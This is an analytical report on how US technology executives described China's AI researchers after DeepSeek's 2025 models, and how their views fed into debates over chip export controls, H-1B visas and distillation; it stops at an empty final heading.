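# What US tech executives said about China's AI researchers after DeepSeek

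## DeepSeek's team and the US policies in dispute in 2025

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou, China, that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng, who had made his money with a hedge fund, founded it in 2023. In January 2025 its newest models came close to the best American ones, and for the next year the heads of US technology companies argued about what that meant, including what it showed about China's researchers. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. Other executives shared his high opinion of those researchers but disagreed with him, and with each other, about how it should affect US limits on selling advanced chips to China and US rules on which skilled foreigners may work in the country.

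DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich told a House hearing in April 2025 that this saves hardware and energy. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did about as well on reasoning tasks as OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download it.

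The cost of V3 drew the most attention and dispute. As DeepSeek itself said, its figure of about $6 million covers only the final training run, which took 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at roughly $2 an hour. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Zegart and Johnston (2025) of Stanford, cites expert estimates closer to half a billion dollars for all the computing.

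Investors had valued Nvidia on the expectation that better AI would need ever more of its chips. On 27 January they sold, and Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, about $600 billion. Zegart and Johnston describe this as the largest one-day loss of any company in US history. The Nasdaq fell 3 percent the same day.

Officials in Washington had thought the United States was far ahead in AI, and DeepSeek made them worry about how small the lead was. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, said in a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast that DeepSeek surprised investors and the CIA but not Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed the company for a couple of years. Officials had some reason to expect a narrow lead. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI told senior officials before it released its first reasoning model that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. That model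 came out in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

In an earlier interview, Liang was asked about the belief that most top AI people are outside China. He said of the people who made V2, the model before V3, that "they are all local", according to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*.

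DeepSeek had published five papers since January 2024, with 223 authors in total. Zegart, who works at Stanford's Hoover Institution, a think tank, and Emerson Johnston, then a master's student, looked up each author in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications. They reconstructed each person's career from the institutions listed there by year. In June 2026 they updated the study for the Hoover Institution, adding the papers on two later models, V3.2 and V4.

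| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Of these, only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Of these, ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In both counts, more than half of the authors with a known history had no recorded affiliation outside China. Only four of the 201 authors in the first count had no recorded affiliation in China.

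Most of the researchers with US experience had not stayed long. Of the 49 in the first count, 31 had a US affiliation for a single year and nine for two to four years. The other nine had stayed five years or more, but only three of them still had a US affiliation in 2025. The most common path, taken by 19 of the 49, began in China, went abroad and ended back in China. Another 11 began in the United States and ended in China. By 2026 there were 13 researchers with five or more years in the United States. Most of them had also returned to China, and the length of a stay did not predict whether someone would go back. Zegart and Johnston see two separate problems for the United States: researchers trained at American institutions leave, and others now train in China and never come.

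The authors with US experience are also the most cited, with an average of 4,108 citations each in 2026. The company's core group, the 31 people who signed every paper, looks more international than the rest. Zegart and Johnston call this group the Key Team. In 2025 they had affiliations for 28 of its members, half of whom had spent time abroad, and no data for the other three. In the update, only ten of the 31 have entirely Chinese careers. The other 21 may not all have worked or studied abroad, because Hoover's summary of the update does not separate those with foreign ties from those with no known history.

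The fall from 14 all-Chinese careers to ten is odd. Anyone who signed all seven papers also signed the first five, so both counts should cover the same 31 people, and a career stops being entirely Chinese only when a foreign entry is added. Either at least four core members of DeepSeek took up foreign affiliations within about a year, or the catalogue's record of their pasts changed, which seems more likely.

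### Weak points in the career data

OpenAlex may also credit papers to the wrong people, because it relies on software to match papers to authors and many Chinese researchers share a name once it is in Latin letters. In Zegart and Johnston's data, Liang moves repeatedly between China and the United States, but Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Chinese news magazine, reports that he took his master's degree at Zhejiang University and never studied abroad. The Hoover data lists Zhenda Xie, a member of the Key Team, with eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an optics society, but the College Towns blog post *Where did the DeepSeek team study* says he was educated entirely in China. DeepSeek authors' affiliations in 2025 supposedly included Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. In the podcast, Zegart took the medical and bioengineering entries as a sign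 that the company hires across disciplines. Some of them more likely belong to other people with the same names, though this is a guess based on how strange the entries look.

If the guess is right, the team is even more home-grown than the study suggests, and the finding about citations is weaker than it looks. A profile that combines two people includes the papers of both, so it will tend to show more citations as well as more countries, even if neither person gained anything from going abroad.

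Affiliation is a poor measure of training. OpenAlex uses the addresses that authors give on their papers, so a single year at an American address might be the end of a doctorate or a short visit. Someone who took a master's degree in London and published nothing there would count as never having left China. The count also includes people who were not researchers. Of V3's 197 authors, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance. These staff are probably more likely than the engineers to be local, which would raise the all-Chinese share.

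Authors without a known affiliation probably push the figure down. They made up a tenth of the 2025 count and nearly a quarter of the 2026 count. In 2025, the ten who had a profile but no listed institution had published very little, and Zegart and Johnston took them for junior staff. If the same is true of the larger group in 2026, many of them may be young people who came straight from Chinese universities. None of these errors looks big enough to overturn the main result, especially as Liang and the Chinese press describe the team in much the same way.

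The case that DeepSeek's people were highly experienced is weaker. Zegart and Johnston use citation counts to rebut press accounts of the researchers as young and untested. The Key Team's median was 501 citations in 2025, against 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 system card, which describes that model's abilities and risks. But this compares DeepSeek's core with OpenAI's whole list, and the median for DeepSeek's whole list was only 249. Citation counts also rise with fame. DeepSeek's overall median reached 681 by 2026, partly because, as the update acknowledges, other researchers had so quickly taken up the company's own 2025 work.

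DeepSeek may not be representative of Chinese AI companies, because it hires in an unusual way. Xinmin Weekly describes a staff made up mostly of new graduates and doctoral interns from top Chinese universities, and an unwritten rule against hiring anyone with more than eight years' experience. A company that recruits like this will have a home-grown team whatever the rest of Chinese AI looks like. The founder of its rival Moonshot AI, by contrast, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon.

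The staff's careers also don't show how much of the models' performance came from the staff's own work. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek published its models' weights but not their training data, as Zegart pointed out in the podcast, so outsiders cannot check directly whether the data included American models' outputs.

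### Chip export controls and the H-1B visa

In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, a shorter paper for Stanford, Zegart and Johnston (2025) concluded that export controls and spending on computing cannot fully meet the challenge alone. That may well be true, but their data cover people, not chips, so they cannot show how much having more or fewer chips would have changed DeepSeek's results.

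Export controls are US rules that limit which advanced AI chips companies may sell to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department introduced them for AI chips in October 2022. Chips above certain performance thresholds need a government licence, which the department has usually refused for China. Nvidia responded by making chips that stayed below the thresholds. One was the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, and which has slower connections between chips than the model Nvidia sold elsewhere. The department tightened the rules to cover such chips in October 2023. Nvidia then made the H20, which calculates far more slowly than its best chips but has large, fast memory, so it is better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 as well, which cost Nvidia billions of dollars, but in July the administration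 said it would allow sales again.

Supporters of the controls argue that developers need chips both to train models and to serve them to customers, so a country with fewer chips will fall behind. Opponents expect Chinese companies to learn to manage with less computing power and to buy from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Both sides could cite V3 and R1 as evidence. DeepSeek had come close to the frontier despite the controls, but it had used a type of chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023.

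The H-1B visa is the main US work visa for skilled foreign employees. An employer applies for a particular person to fill a job that normally requires at least a bachelor's degree. The visa lasts up to three years, and the employer can usually extend it to six. Congress caps new H-1Bs for companies at 85,000 a year, 20,000 of them reserved for people with advanced degrees from US universities. Universities are exempt from the cap as employers. Applications far exceed the cap, so the government holds a lottery. A Chinese student who finishes a doctorate in California and has an offer from an American AI company can work for a while on a student visa, but will usually need to win the lottery to stay. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 fee to new applications for workers outside the country.

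It is hard to say whether easier visas would have kept any of DeepSeek's authors in America, because OpenAlex doesn't record why people move. A visiting student who always planned to go home after a year looks the same in the data as an engineer who lost the visa lottery.

### Chinese-origin and working in China

"Chinese AI researchers" can mean researchers of Chinese origin or researchers working in China. A Chinese-origin researcher is someone whose first university degree is from China. People who count talent use the degree as a stand-in for nationality, which is hard to find in public records. A researcher working in China has a job at a company, university or institute there, whatever their origin.

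*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026, sampled more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading annual AI research conference. Of these, 57 percent were of Chinese origin, meaning they earned their first degrees in China, and 41 percent worked in China. Among the Chinese-origin researchers, 69 percent now work in China, or about 39 percent of the whole sample. Researchers with first degrees from elsewhere make up most of the remaining two percentage points. Ma and Yang think tighter US visa rules, particularly for Chinese graduate students in technical subjects, are one likely reason why more now stay in China than in 2022.

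Chip limits affect researchers working in China, but not a Chinese-origin researcher at Google in California, who can use as many chips as Google will pay for. Visa rules help determine which country that researcher works in. Zizheng Pan, for example, spent time at Nvidia before he joined DeepSeek. His move added one researcher to the number working in China without changing the total number of Chinese-origin researchers. Zhiding Yu, a senior research scientist at Nvidia, praised him in a post on X that College Towns quotes. Yu wrote that many of Nvidia's best people come from China and "don't have to succeed only in a US company".

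## Jensen Huang's claim that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese

Huang said that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese at least seven times between April and December 2025, to audiences that included Washington policymakers, Wall Street investors and attendees at a Beijing trade fair. Sometimes he meant Chinese researchers anywhere in the world, and sometimes he meant researchers in China. In the latest counts, half or somewhat more of the world's AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and about two-fifths work in China. His argument about chips depends on the researchers working in China.

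### From "are Chinese" to "in China"

On 30 April 2025, Huang spoke at the Hill and Valley Forum, a Washington gathering of technology investors and politicians. The host, Jacob Helberg, asked what the government should do to win the AI race. Huang answered that a country has to know its own strengths and weaknesses, and that this race has no end. He said that intellectual capital is what counts at the level of technology, and that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. He only asked his listeners to take this into account, and drew no conclusion about chips. A Chinese translation of the transcript, *Jensen Huang 於 Hill & Valley Forum 2025 的訪談逐字稿*, renders "Chinese" as 華人, a word for ethnic Chinese people anywhere. That would include Huang, who was born in Taiwan and went to school in Kentucky and Oregon.

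By the time Huang gave his keynote at Computex, a trade show in Taipei, on 19 May, the Trump administration had restricted the H20 and he was using the figure to argue against chip limits. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), held just after the keynote, he discussed the "diffusion rule", a Biden-era plan to ration AI chips to much of the world, which the new administration had dropped. He said that "50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese" and that America was not going to stop them from advancing AI. He still meant people of Chinese origin wherever they worked, because he then pointed out how many researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind come from China. But a few sentences later he applied the figure to developers in China, saying it made no sense for America to stay out of the Chinese market, "where 50% of the developers are".

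He changed the claim's meaning in the same way at Computex, telling reporters that "China is where 50% of the world's AI researchers are", according to the partial transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). So the change was his own and did not come from careless reporting. Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese* (2025) reports that his criticism of the chip limits was widely shared in China.

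In July he gave two more versions of the claim. On a podcast of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, he said that more than half of AI developers are in China, according to a paraphrase by Muhammad Zuhair of the technology site Wccftech. The Singju Post (2025) dates the podcast to 14 July. Days later, at a supply chain expo in Beijing, he said that China's education system trains roughly half the world's AI researchers, as zhangxinyue reported in *Nvidia CEO Says Robotics Will Drive Next Wave of AI*. This version is closest to what the talent counts measure, since they go by where people studied.

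Huang spoke to institutional investors in New York on 6 October (date from LongPort, 2025). According to the transcript from the host, the trading firm Citadel Securities, he said that "China has about 50% of the world's AI researchers", just after remarking that a lot of them are in China. In *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, Fortune's Jason Ma (2025) took this to mean that half the researchers are in China, which is a fair reading. At Nvidia's conference in Washington later that month, Huang warned against any policy that would make America lose half of the world's AI developers.

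On 3 December he returned to the original wording at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he says "50 percent of the world's AI researchers are Chinese" between remarks about China's science universities and its share of AI patents. He was answering a question about the Chinese ecosystem, so a listener would naturally have pictured people in China.

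Huang made stronger claims in 2026. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that China had plenty of chips and most of the AI researchers. According to IT之家's *黄仁勋：中国AI注定崛起，原因只有一个* (2026), he told Bloomberg on 25 July that China may train more AI talent each year than all other countries combined. He said China is bound to produce excellent AI because talent is the most important part of building it. He added that he was glad so many Chinese researchers stay in Silicon Valley.

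Huang gave no source for the 50 percent figure in any of these talks. It may come from MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked authors at NeurIPS until it closed in 2025. When he began using the figure, the best-known count was MacroPolo's for 2022, in which a little under half of the authors were of Chinese origin.

### What the counts show

The Carnegie Endowment's September 2026 study continues MacroPolo's series using the same basic method. It is the best test of Huang's claim because it separates where authors earned their first degree from where they work. It also covers the conference held in the year he made most of these remarks.

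| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China, any origin | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the US, any origin | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin and working in China | 26% | 39% |
| Chinese-origin and working abroad | 20% | 18% |

The last two rows are calculations from the retention rate, the share of Chinese-origin authors who now work in China. That rate was 57 percent in 2022 and 69 percent in 2025. In 2025, Chinese-origin authors, meaning those who took their first degree in China, made up 57 percent of the pool. Multiplying that share by the 69 percent retention rate gives about 39 percent of the pool who stayed in or returned to China, and leaves about 18 percent who work abroad.

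The claim that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese was slightly high for 2022 and is now too low. Huang's looser wording, that half are in China, is still too high, but the share has risen from 27 percent in 2022 to 41 percent, and if the trend continues the claim could become true within a few years. Almost all the change comes from Chinese-origin researchers who stayed in China. Their share of the pool grew by 13 percentage points in three years, while the share of Chinese-origin researchers working abroad shrank by about two.

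The United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers, while China had a net loss of 1,729, according to the Carnegie study. For every American-origin researcher working in China, 30 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

The Economist took its own sample from the same conference. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, half of the presenting researchers had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, and about 37 percent were based there. These figures may be lower than Carnegie's 57 and 41 percent because The Economist sampled presenters instead of all authors. In both samples, about 70 percent of those with Chinese first degrees stayed in China.

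The data firm Digital Science counts active AI researchers in general, a much wider group. City AM reports that China has more of them than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. This comparison is the best support for "half are in China", but it leaves out India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and all other countries. If those countries had a quarter of the world's researchers, China could outnumber the other three with 38 percent of the world total. Nearly half of the researchers in China are still students, compared with about 30 percent in the West.

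Huang's July 2026 remark is harder to check, because it concerns how many people China trains each year, while the conference samples include people who graduated in any year. But if 57 percent of elite authors took their first degree in China, Chinese universities produced more of them than those of all other countries combined, and the share is rising. Huang is probably right about elite researchers, as long as "train" means a first degree. China's lead in doctorates is less certain, because only about three-fifths of the Chinese graduates in The Economist's sample continued their studies in China.

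The NeurIPS figures come from one conference, which favours people who write research papers over those who build data sets, computing clusters or products. A researcher's first degree may also not match their nationality. A student from Shanghai who takes a bachelor's degree at MIT counts as American, and a Korean who takes one at Tsinghua counts as Chinese. None of the counts measures the share of researchers who are 華人 (ethnically Chinese), the term used in the Chinese transcript. That share would probably be higher than 57 percent.

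The samples can miss researchers at companies that publish little, which is a bigger problem. Google had more authors than any other institution in 2022, but Peking University had the most in 2025, perhaps partly because Google changed what it lets its staff publish. If American companies withhold more research than Chinese ones do, the samples miss people who work in the United States, and the true share working in China is below 41 percent.

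The available information about staff inside these companies varies too much to correct for this. According to a leaked list from June 2025, half the researchers at Meta's new superintelligence lab were from China. The Economist found that only 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, but those contributors included marketing and design staff.

The method also changed a little between editions. Carnegie used AI tools to classify its authors, while the 2022 edition relied on a much smaller random sample. This change could explain some of the rise since 2022, but probably not much, since The Economist also found a steep rise.

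### The argument about chips

Huang's case against strict chip limits begins with the quality of China's AI researchers. China has a huge number of them, and DeepSeek, most of whose authors have no recorded career outside China, shows how good they are. They will not stop working because Nvidia can't sell to them. In a July 2025 interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, which Geopolitechs (2025) published in full, Huang explained why by describing AI as a stack of layers, with chips at the bottom and then networks, software and models. When one layer is weak, engineers make up for it in the layer above or below. As an example, he said DeepSeek had designed R1 around the limits of the H20. He said China's AI market would advance "with or without" Nvidia because Huawei and others would fill the gap.

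Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform the company has developed over many years. Huang described a loop to Stratechery in which more Nvidia chips in the world attract more developers, whose work makes the chips more useful, so more customers buy them. If China's developers can't get Nvidia's chips, they will start the same loop on Chinese ones.

At CSIS, Huang compared this with 5G. Western governments had tried to isolate Huawei, but it had a billion phone users to itself in China. It grew by serving them, then exported its equipment along the Belt and Road, China's network of overseas infrastructure projects. He expects China's AI researchers to build a complete Chinese stack, from chips to applications, and then sell it abroad in the same way.

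Huang therefore thinks America does better if Chinese researchers work on American chips. He told reporters at Computex that it was "a gift to us" that DeepSeek had built on Nvidia. But he does not ask for unlimited sales. He told investors in New York that the right policy would balance staying ahead with winning developers, and he said at CSIS that American companies should get the best chips first.

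The talent counts support the premise of Huang's argument. The relevant figure is the 41 percent working in China, since the chip limits don't affect the 18 percent abroad. Huang's 50 percent is about a fifth too high, but 41 percent is still a larger share than the United States has, so the correction weakens his argument only slightly.

The researcher counts do not show that chip limits can't hold China back, because a large pool of talent could just as well make each extra chip more useful in China than elsewhere. Settling the question requires looking at computing power.

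On computing power, the evidence mostly goes against Huang. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and roughly 10 percent in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that export controls and a lack of capital leave Chinese labs short of computing power. A commentary from King's College London argues that Chinese AI chips are slower and use more energy, which cancels much of the advantage Huang sees in China's cheap electricity.

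Smuggling complicates this. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing. The export controls clearly don't stop all the chips, but people would hardly go to such trouble to get Nvidia's if Chinese ones worked nearly as well.

Huang told Stratechery that anyone who thought banning the H20 would cut off China's ability to do AI was "deeply uninformed", and he is surely right. But slowing China down is a more modest aim, and some of his other remarks are consistent with it. At CSIS he said America's best models were about six months ahead and its chips generations ahead.

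DeepSeek is also weaker evidence than Huang suggests. He told CCTV that its models "were built on" H20s, but DeepSeek trained V3, R1's base model, on H800s, which are better for training. So R1 shows that a good Chinese team could do a lot with chips only slightly below the best. Huang also told the reporters in Taipei that reasoning models like R1 had raised the need for computing by 100 to 1,000 times. If so, a chip shortage hurts more than it did before.

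The step about developers has better support, because Chinese customers do switch to domestic chips when they have to. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and CCTV cited figures from the market researcher IDC in which the Chinese-made share of AI accelerator cards rose from 14 percent in 2023 to 34.6 percent in 2024. But the talent counts sample elite researchers, and can't be used to work out whether half the world's developers are in China. NeurIPS had fewer than 26,000 authors in 2025, while Huang puts the number of software developers worldwide at about 30 million.

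Lifting the limits also might not bring those developers back, because Beijing may want them to use Chinese chips. By October 2025, Chinese regulators had reportedly told companies not to buy the chips Nvidia had designed for their market. Huang joked at CSIS that Nvidia must be the first company in history banned by both sides.

Even if they did come back, America would gain developers for Nvidia's platform but give Chinese companies computing power for models that compete with American ones. Better researchers make both effects larger, since they add more to the platform and get more out of every chip. So even an accurate count of researchers isn't enough to judge whether the sale is a good idea. That also depends on how much a lead in models is worth compared with a lead in chips and software.

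Washington has since moved partly towards Huang's position. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has allowed some sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, case by case. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang gave no figure for Chinese researchers and still argued that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology.

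## Other executives' conclusions: tighter chip limits and easier visas

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shared Huang's high opinion of Chinese researchers but concluded that America should sell China fewer chips. OpenAI questioned how much credit DeepSeek deserved for its models. Huang and other executives and investors wanted America to recruit more of the world's researchers.

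### Amodei's case for tighter chip limits

Amodei made his argument in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in late January 2025. He called DeepSeek's staff "simply very talented engineers" who show why China is a serious competitor. He thought they seemed like curious researchers who wanted to make useful technology, and he did not see the company as an adversary. But he worried about the authoritarian government they answer to.

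Amodei starts from a pattern he and his co-founders helped document at OpenAI, which is that models get steadily better as developers use more computing power to train them. He supposes, for illustration, that a $1 million model solves 20 percent of some important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Engineers also keep finding cheaper ways to reach each level, and he guessed that the cost falls by a factor of about four each year. Companies put the savings into smarter models, because those are worth so much more. A couple of months later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that spending was still rising about tenfold a year.

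By this estimate, V3 was roughly on schedule. On the usual trend, someone should by then have matched the previous year's American models at a third or a quarter of the cost. V3 was somewhat weaker than those models, which Amodei counted as another factor of two, so even a cost eight times lower would have been normal. What was new was that a Chinese company had got there first. R1 impressed him less, because training models to reason was so new that any lab with a good base model could make huge gains by increasing its spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million.

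He also did not think DeepSeek had been very short of chips. It reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and he guessed the big American labs had only two or three times as many. So DeepSeek showed what good engineers can do with a fairly large supply of chips.

Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have those chips. China already had the engineers, and labs in both countries would soon be using DeepSeek's efficiency methods, so chips were what China might lack. He told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that whether DeepSeek kept making near-frontier models depended on how many chips it could get.

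He doubted that smugglers could fill the gap, because $1 billion of trade can be hidden but $10 billion is hard to hide. This looks too optimistic, since Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 chips smuggled through 2025 would be worth about $13 billion at the price his own figures imply, about $20,000 a chip. Still, 660,000 chips is well short of millions.

Amodei also argues that better engineering makes the limits more important. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that if a billion dollars of computing now buys a much smarter model, stopping a rival from getting that model matters more. But in his own illustration, doubling both countries' efficiency raises the $10 million model from 40 to about 46 percent and the $100 million model from 60 to about 66, so the lead is still 20 points. The limits therefore matter more only if the same lead is worth more when both models are more capable.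 Amodei thinks it may be, because AI systems can eventually help build smarter ones, which could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

Talent is a bigger problem for Amodei's argument when one side keeps its discoveries secret. He says companies occasionally find a tenfold improvement, which in his illustration would make up for having a tenth as many chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could copy them, but a Chinese company that kept its best ideas secret could make a lot of progress with fewer chips.

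By contrast, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the same week, argues that scarcity is leading Chinese engineers to use computing more efficiently, so the limits may be speeding up China's progress. Amodei disputed this reasoning in his essay, writing that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals, so the limits were not the main reason it innovated. But if the limits barely affected DeepSeek, its success is poor evidence both for the Brookings argument and for Amodei's own claim that the limits were working.

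Amodei disagrees with Huang partly about timing. Huang warns that the limits will help Chinese chipmakers catch up. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this was probably correct over 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. He therefore wanted to ban the H20 as well, which the government restricted about two months later. Anthropic kept to this position. In June 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark asked Congress in written testimony to maintain and strengthen the chip limits (Clark, 2025).

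In the interview, Amodei also gave a safety reason. If the two countries are level, neither can risk slowing down. If America is two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. He thought two years was the largest lead possible and admitted the plan might be futile.

So far the lead looks much smaller than that. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). This counts against Amodei's view that chips would decide who stays near the frontier, since China has far less computing power. The evidence is imperfect because smuggling and permitted sales weakened the limits he had asked for.

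ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, asked what Amodei would say to Chinese students in the West who wondered why they should work for him. Amodei said the dispute was not between Chinese and American people. He said Anthropic was excited to have talent from around the world and that he had "no beef with talented researchers and engineers, no matter where they work". He objected to authoritarian government, and said his view would be completely different if China had become more liberal.

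He hoped DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the United States, for Anthropic or another company. Failing that, he hoped they would take the risks of AI seriously. In Anthropic's tests, DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other at refusing to give out information about biological weapons, although he did not think current models were dangerous in this way yet.

### OpenAI's complaint about distillation

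Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. If it had, DeepSeek's results depended partly on the work of the Americans who built those models, and are weaker evidence of what a Chinese team can do by itself. Amodei did not take sides. In his essay, he accepted DeepSeek's account of how it trained its models, and he told ChinaTalk that he had not looked closely at the evidence and could not say whether the reports were accurate.

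Distillation might explain some of R1's skill at answering questions, but it could hardly explain V3's efficiency, which impressed Amodei most. He singled out how DeepSeek managed the memory that a model keeps of text it has already processed, and how far it had pushed the design in which only part of the model handles each fragment of text. DeepSeek's engineers would not have learned how to do either from another model's answers.

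OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised DeepSeek's staff despite the complaint. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him in May 2025 how big a deal DeepSeek was, he said it was not a huge one, but that "incredibly talented people" worked there and he expected more great models.

Other companies have since faced the same accusation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms of use, but it is common and not in itself illegal. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

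In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits better with V3's engineering and the number of elite researchers now working in China, though neither shows how much distillation contributed. An accusation made in 2026 also can't settle what DeepSeek did in 2024.

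If the official is right, neither chip limits nor visa rules address the main problem, and the companies that sell access to American models would have to do most of the work of stopping it.

### The case for recruiting more researchers

Speakers also made several appeals for immigration at the Hill and Valley Forum, where Huang gave his 50 percent figure in April 2025. Josh Wolfe, founder of the investment firm Lux Capital, hoped for a "brain drain coming from China" and perhaps other adversaries, according to *Inside Washington's tech summit* (Confino, 2025). Qasar Younis runs Applied Intuition, which develops autonomous vehicles, some for military use. He said America should find ways to attract people with doctorates from China or Russia who want to come.

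Other speakers talked only about talent in general. Josh Kushner, who founded Thrive Capital, said the best people in the world should be in America. Vinod Khosla, a major investor in OpenAI, called too little immigration one of the biggest risks to America's lead over China and proposed trying to attract people with doctorates in mathematics, physics or AI.

No speaker mentioned the H-1B visa. It had divided Republicans a few months earlier, when Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy defended it against people who wanted less immigration of every kind. The speakers may have been careful because the administration was stripping foreign students of their legal status at the time.

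At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on 8 May 2025, energy and building permits took up more time than immigration. Tech Policy Press published the full session in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Senator Andy Kim asked Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, to grade how well America develops talent. She gave no grade, but said the country had very good engineers and needed more of them. She said that having the best also meant having the best international students, and named high-skilled immigration as a way to bring the best people to work in the United States. Kim's office quoted her the next day in a press release, *Senator Kim Highlights High-Skilled Immigration as Tool to Boost America's Competitive Edge* (2025).

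Altman told the senators that America had many of the most talented researchers but that there were more elsewhere, and "we should try to get them all here". When a senator asked whether American investors should be funding Chinese AI companies, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that America should bring the world's best people in and give them access to venture capital there. He said that doing this had been America's greatest advantage through 50 years of digital technology.

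Su, Altman and Smith did not mention Chinese researchers when they talked about recruitment. But Chinese researchers make up more than half of Carnegie's 2025 sample, so an effort to recruit the world's best AI researchers would have to include many of them.

Huang was more direct at Nvidia's Washington conference in October 2025. He repeated that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese and pointed out that many work in American labs, according to Axios' *Trump looms large over Nvidia conference* (2025). He said it was extremely important that immigrants like him still want to study in America and build their lives there. His figure supports this point better than it supports his argument about chips, because recruitment depends on where researchers come from.

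A month earlier, he had been gentler about the new $100,000 H-1B fee. In a September podcast with the investor Brad Gerstner, transcribed by Singju Post (2025), he called it "a great start" and said he hoped it was not the end. He thought it probably set the bar a little too high and might lead companies to invest outside the United States. He first said it would at least eliminate illegal immigration, but when Gerstner asked how, he changed this to abuse of the H-1B. Gerstner objected that the fee favours big companies over start-ups, which already struggle to afford such workers.

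Since the fee covers workers outside the United States, it should matter more to a company that hires straight from a university in Beijing than to one that hires a Chinese student who has just graduated in California.

Huang sounded more worried about whether Chinese students still wanted to come. Gerstner passed on an estimate from a Chinese researcher at a leading American lab that three years earlier, 90 percent of the top AI graduates of Chinese universities had wanted to move to America and had done so. The figure was now 10 or 15 percent. Huang did not confirm the numbers, but said he saw more Chinese students in America thinking of going elsewhere, many of them to Europe. He called this an early sign of a future problem. He said America could compete with China but should "be careful not to be tough on Chinese".

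The first number is probably too high. In the 2022 conference sample, 57 percent of Chinese-origin researchers were already working in China. That sample doesn't directly measure each year's graduates, but it would be hard to reconcile with such a high rate of departure. The estimate is more believable as a sign of the direction of change.

### Whether Chinese researchers stay in America

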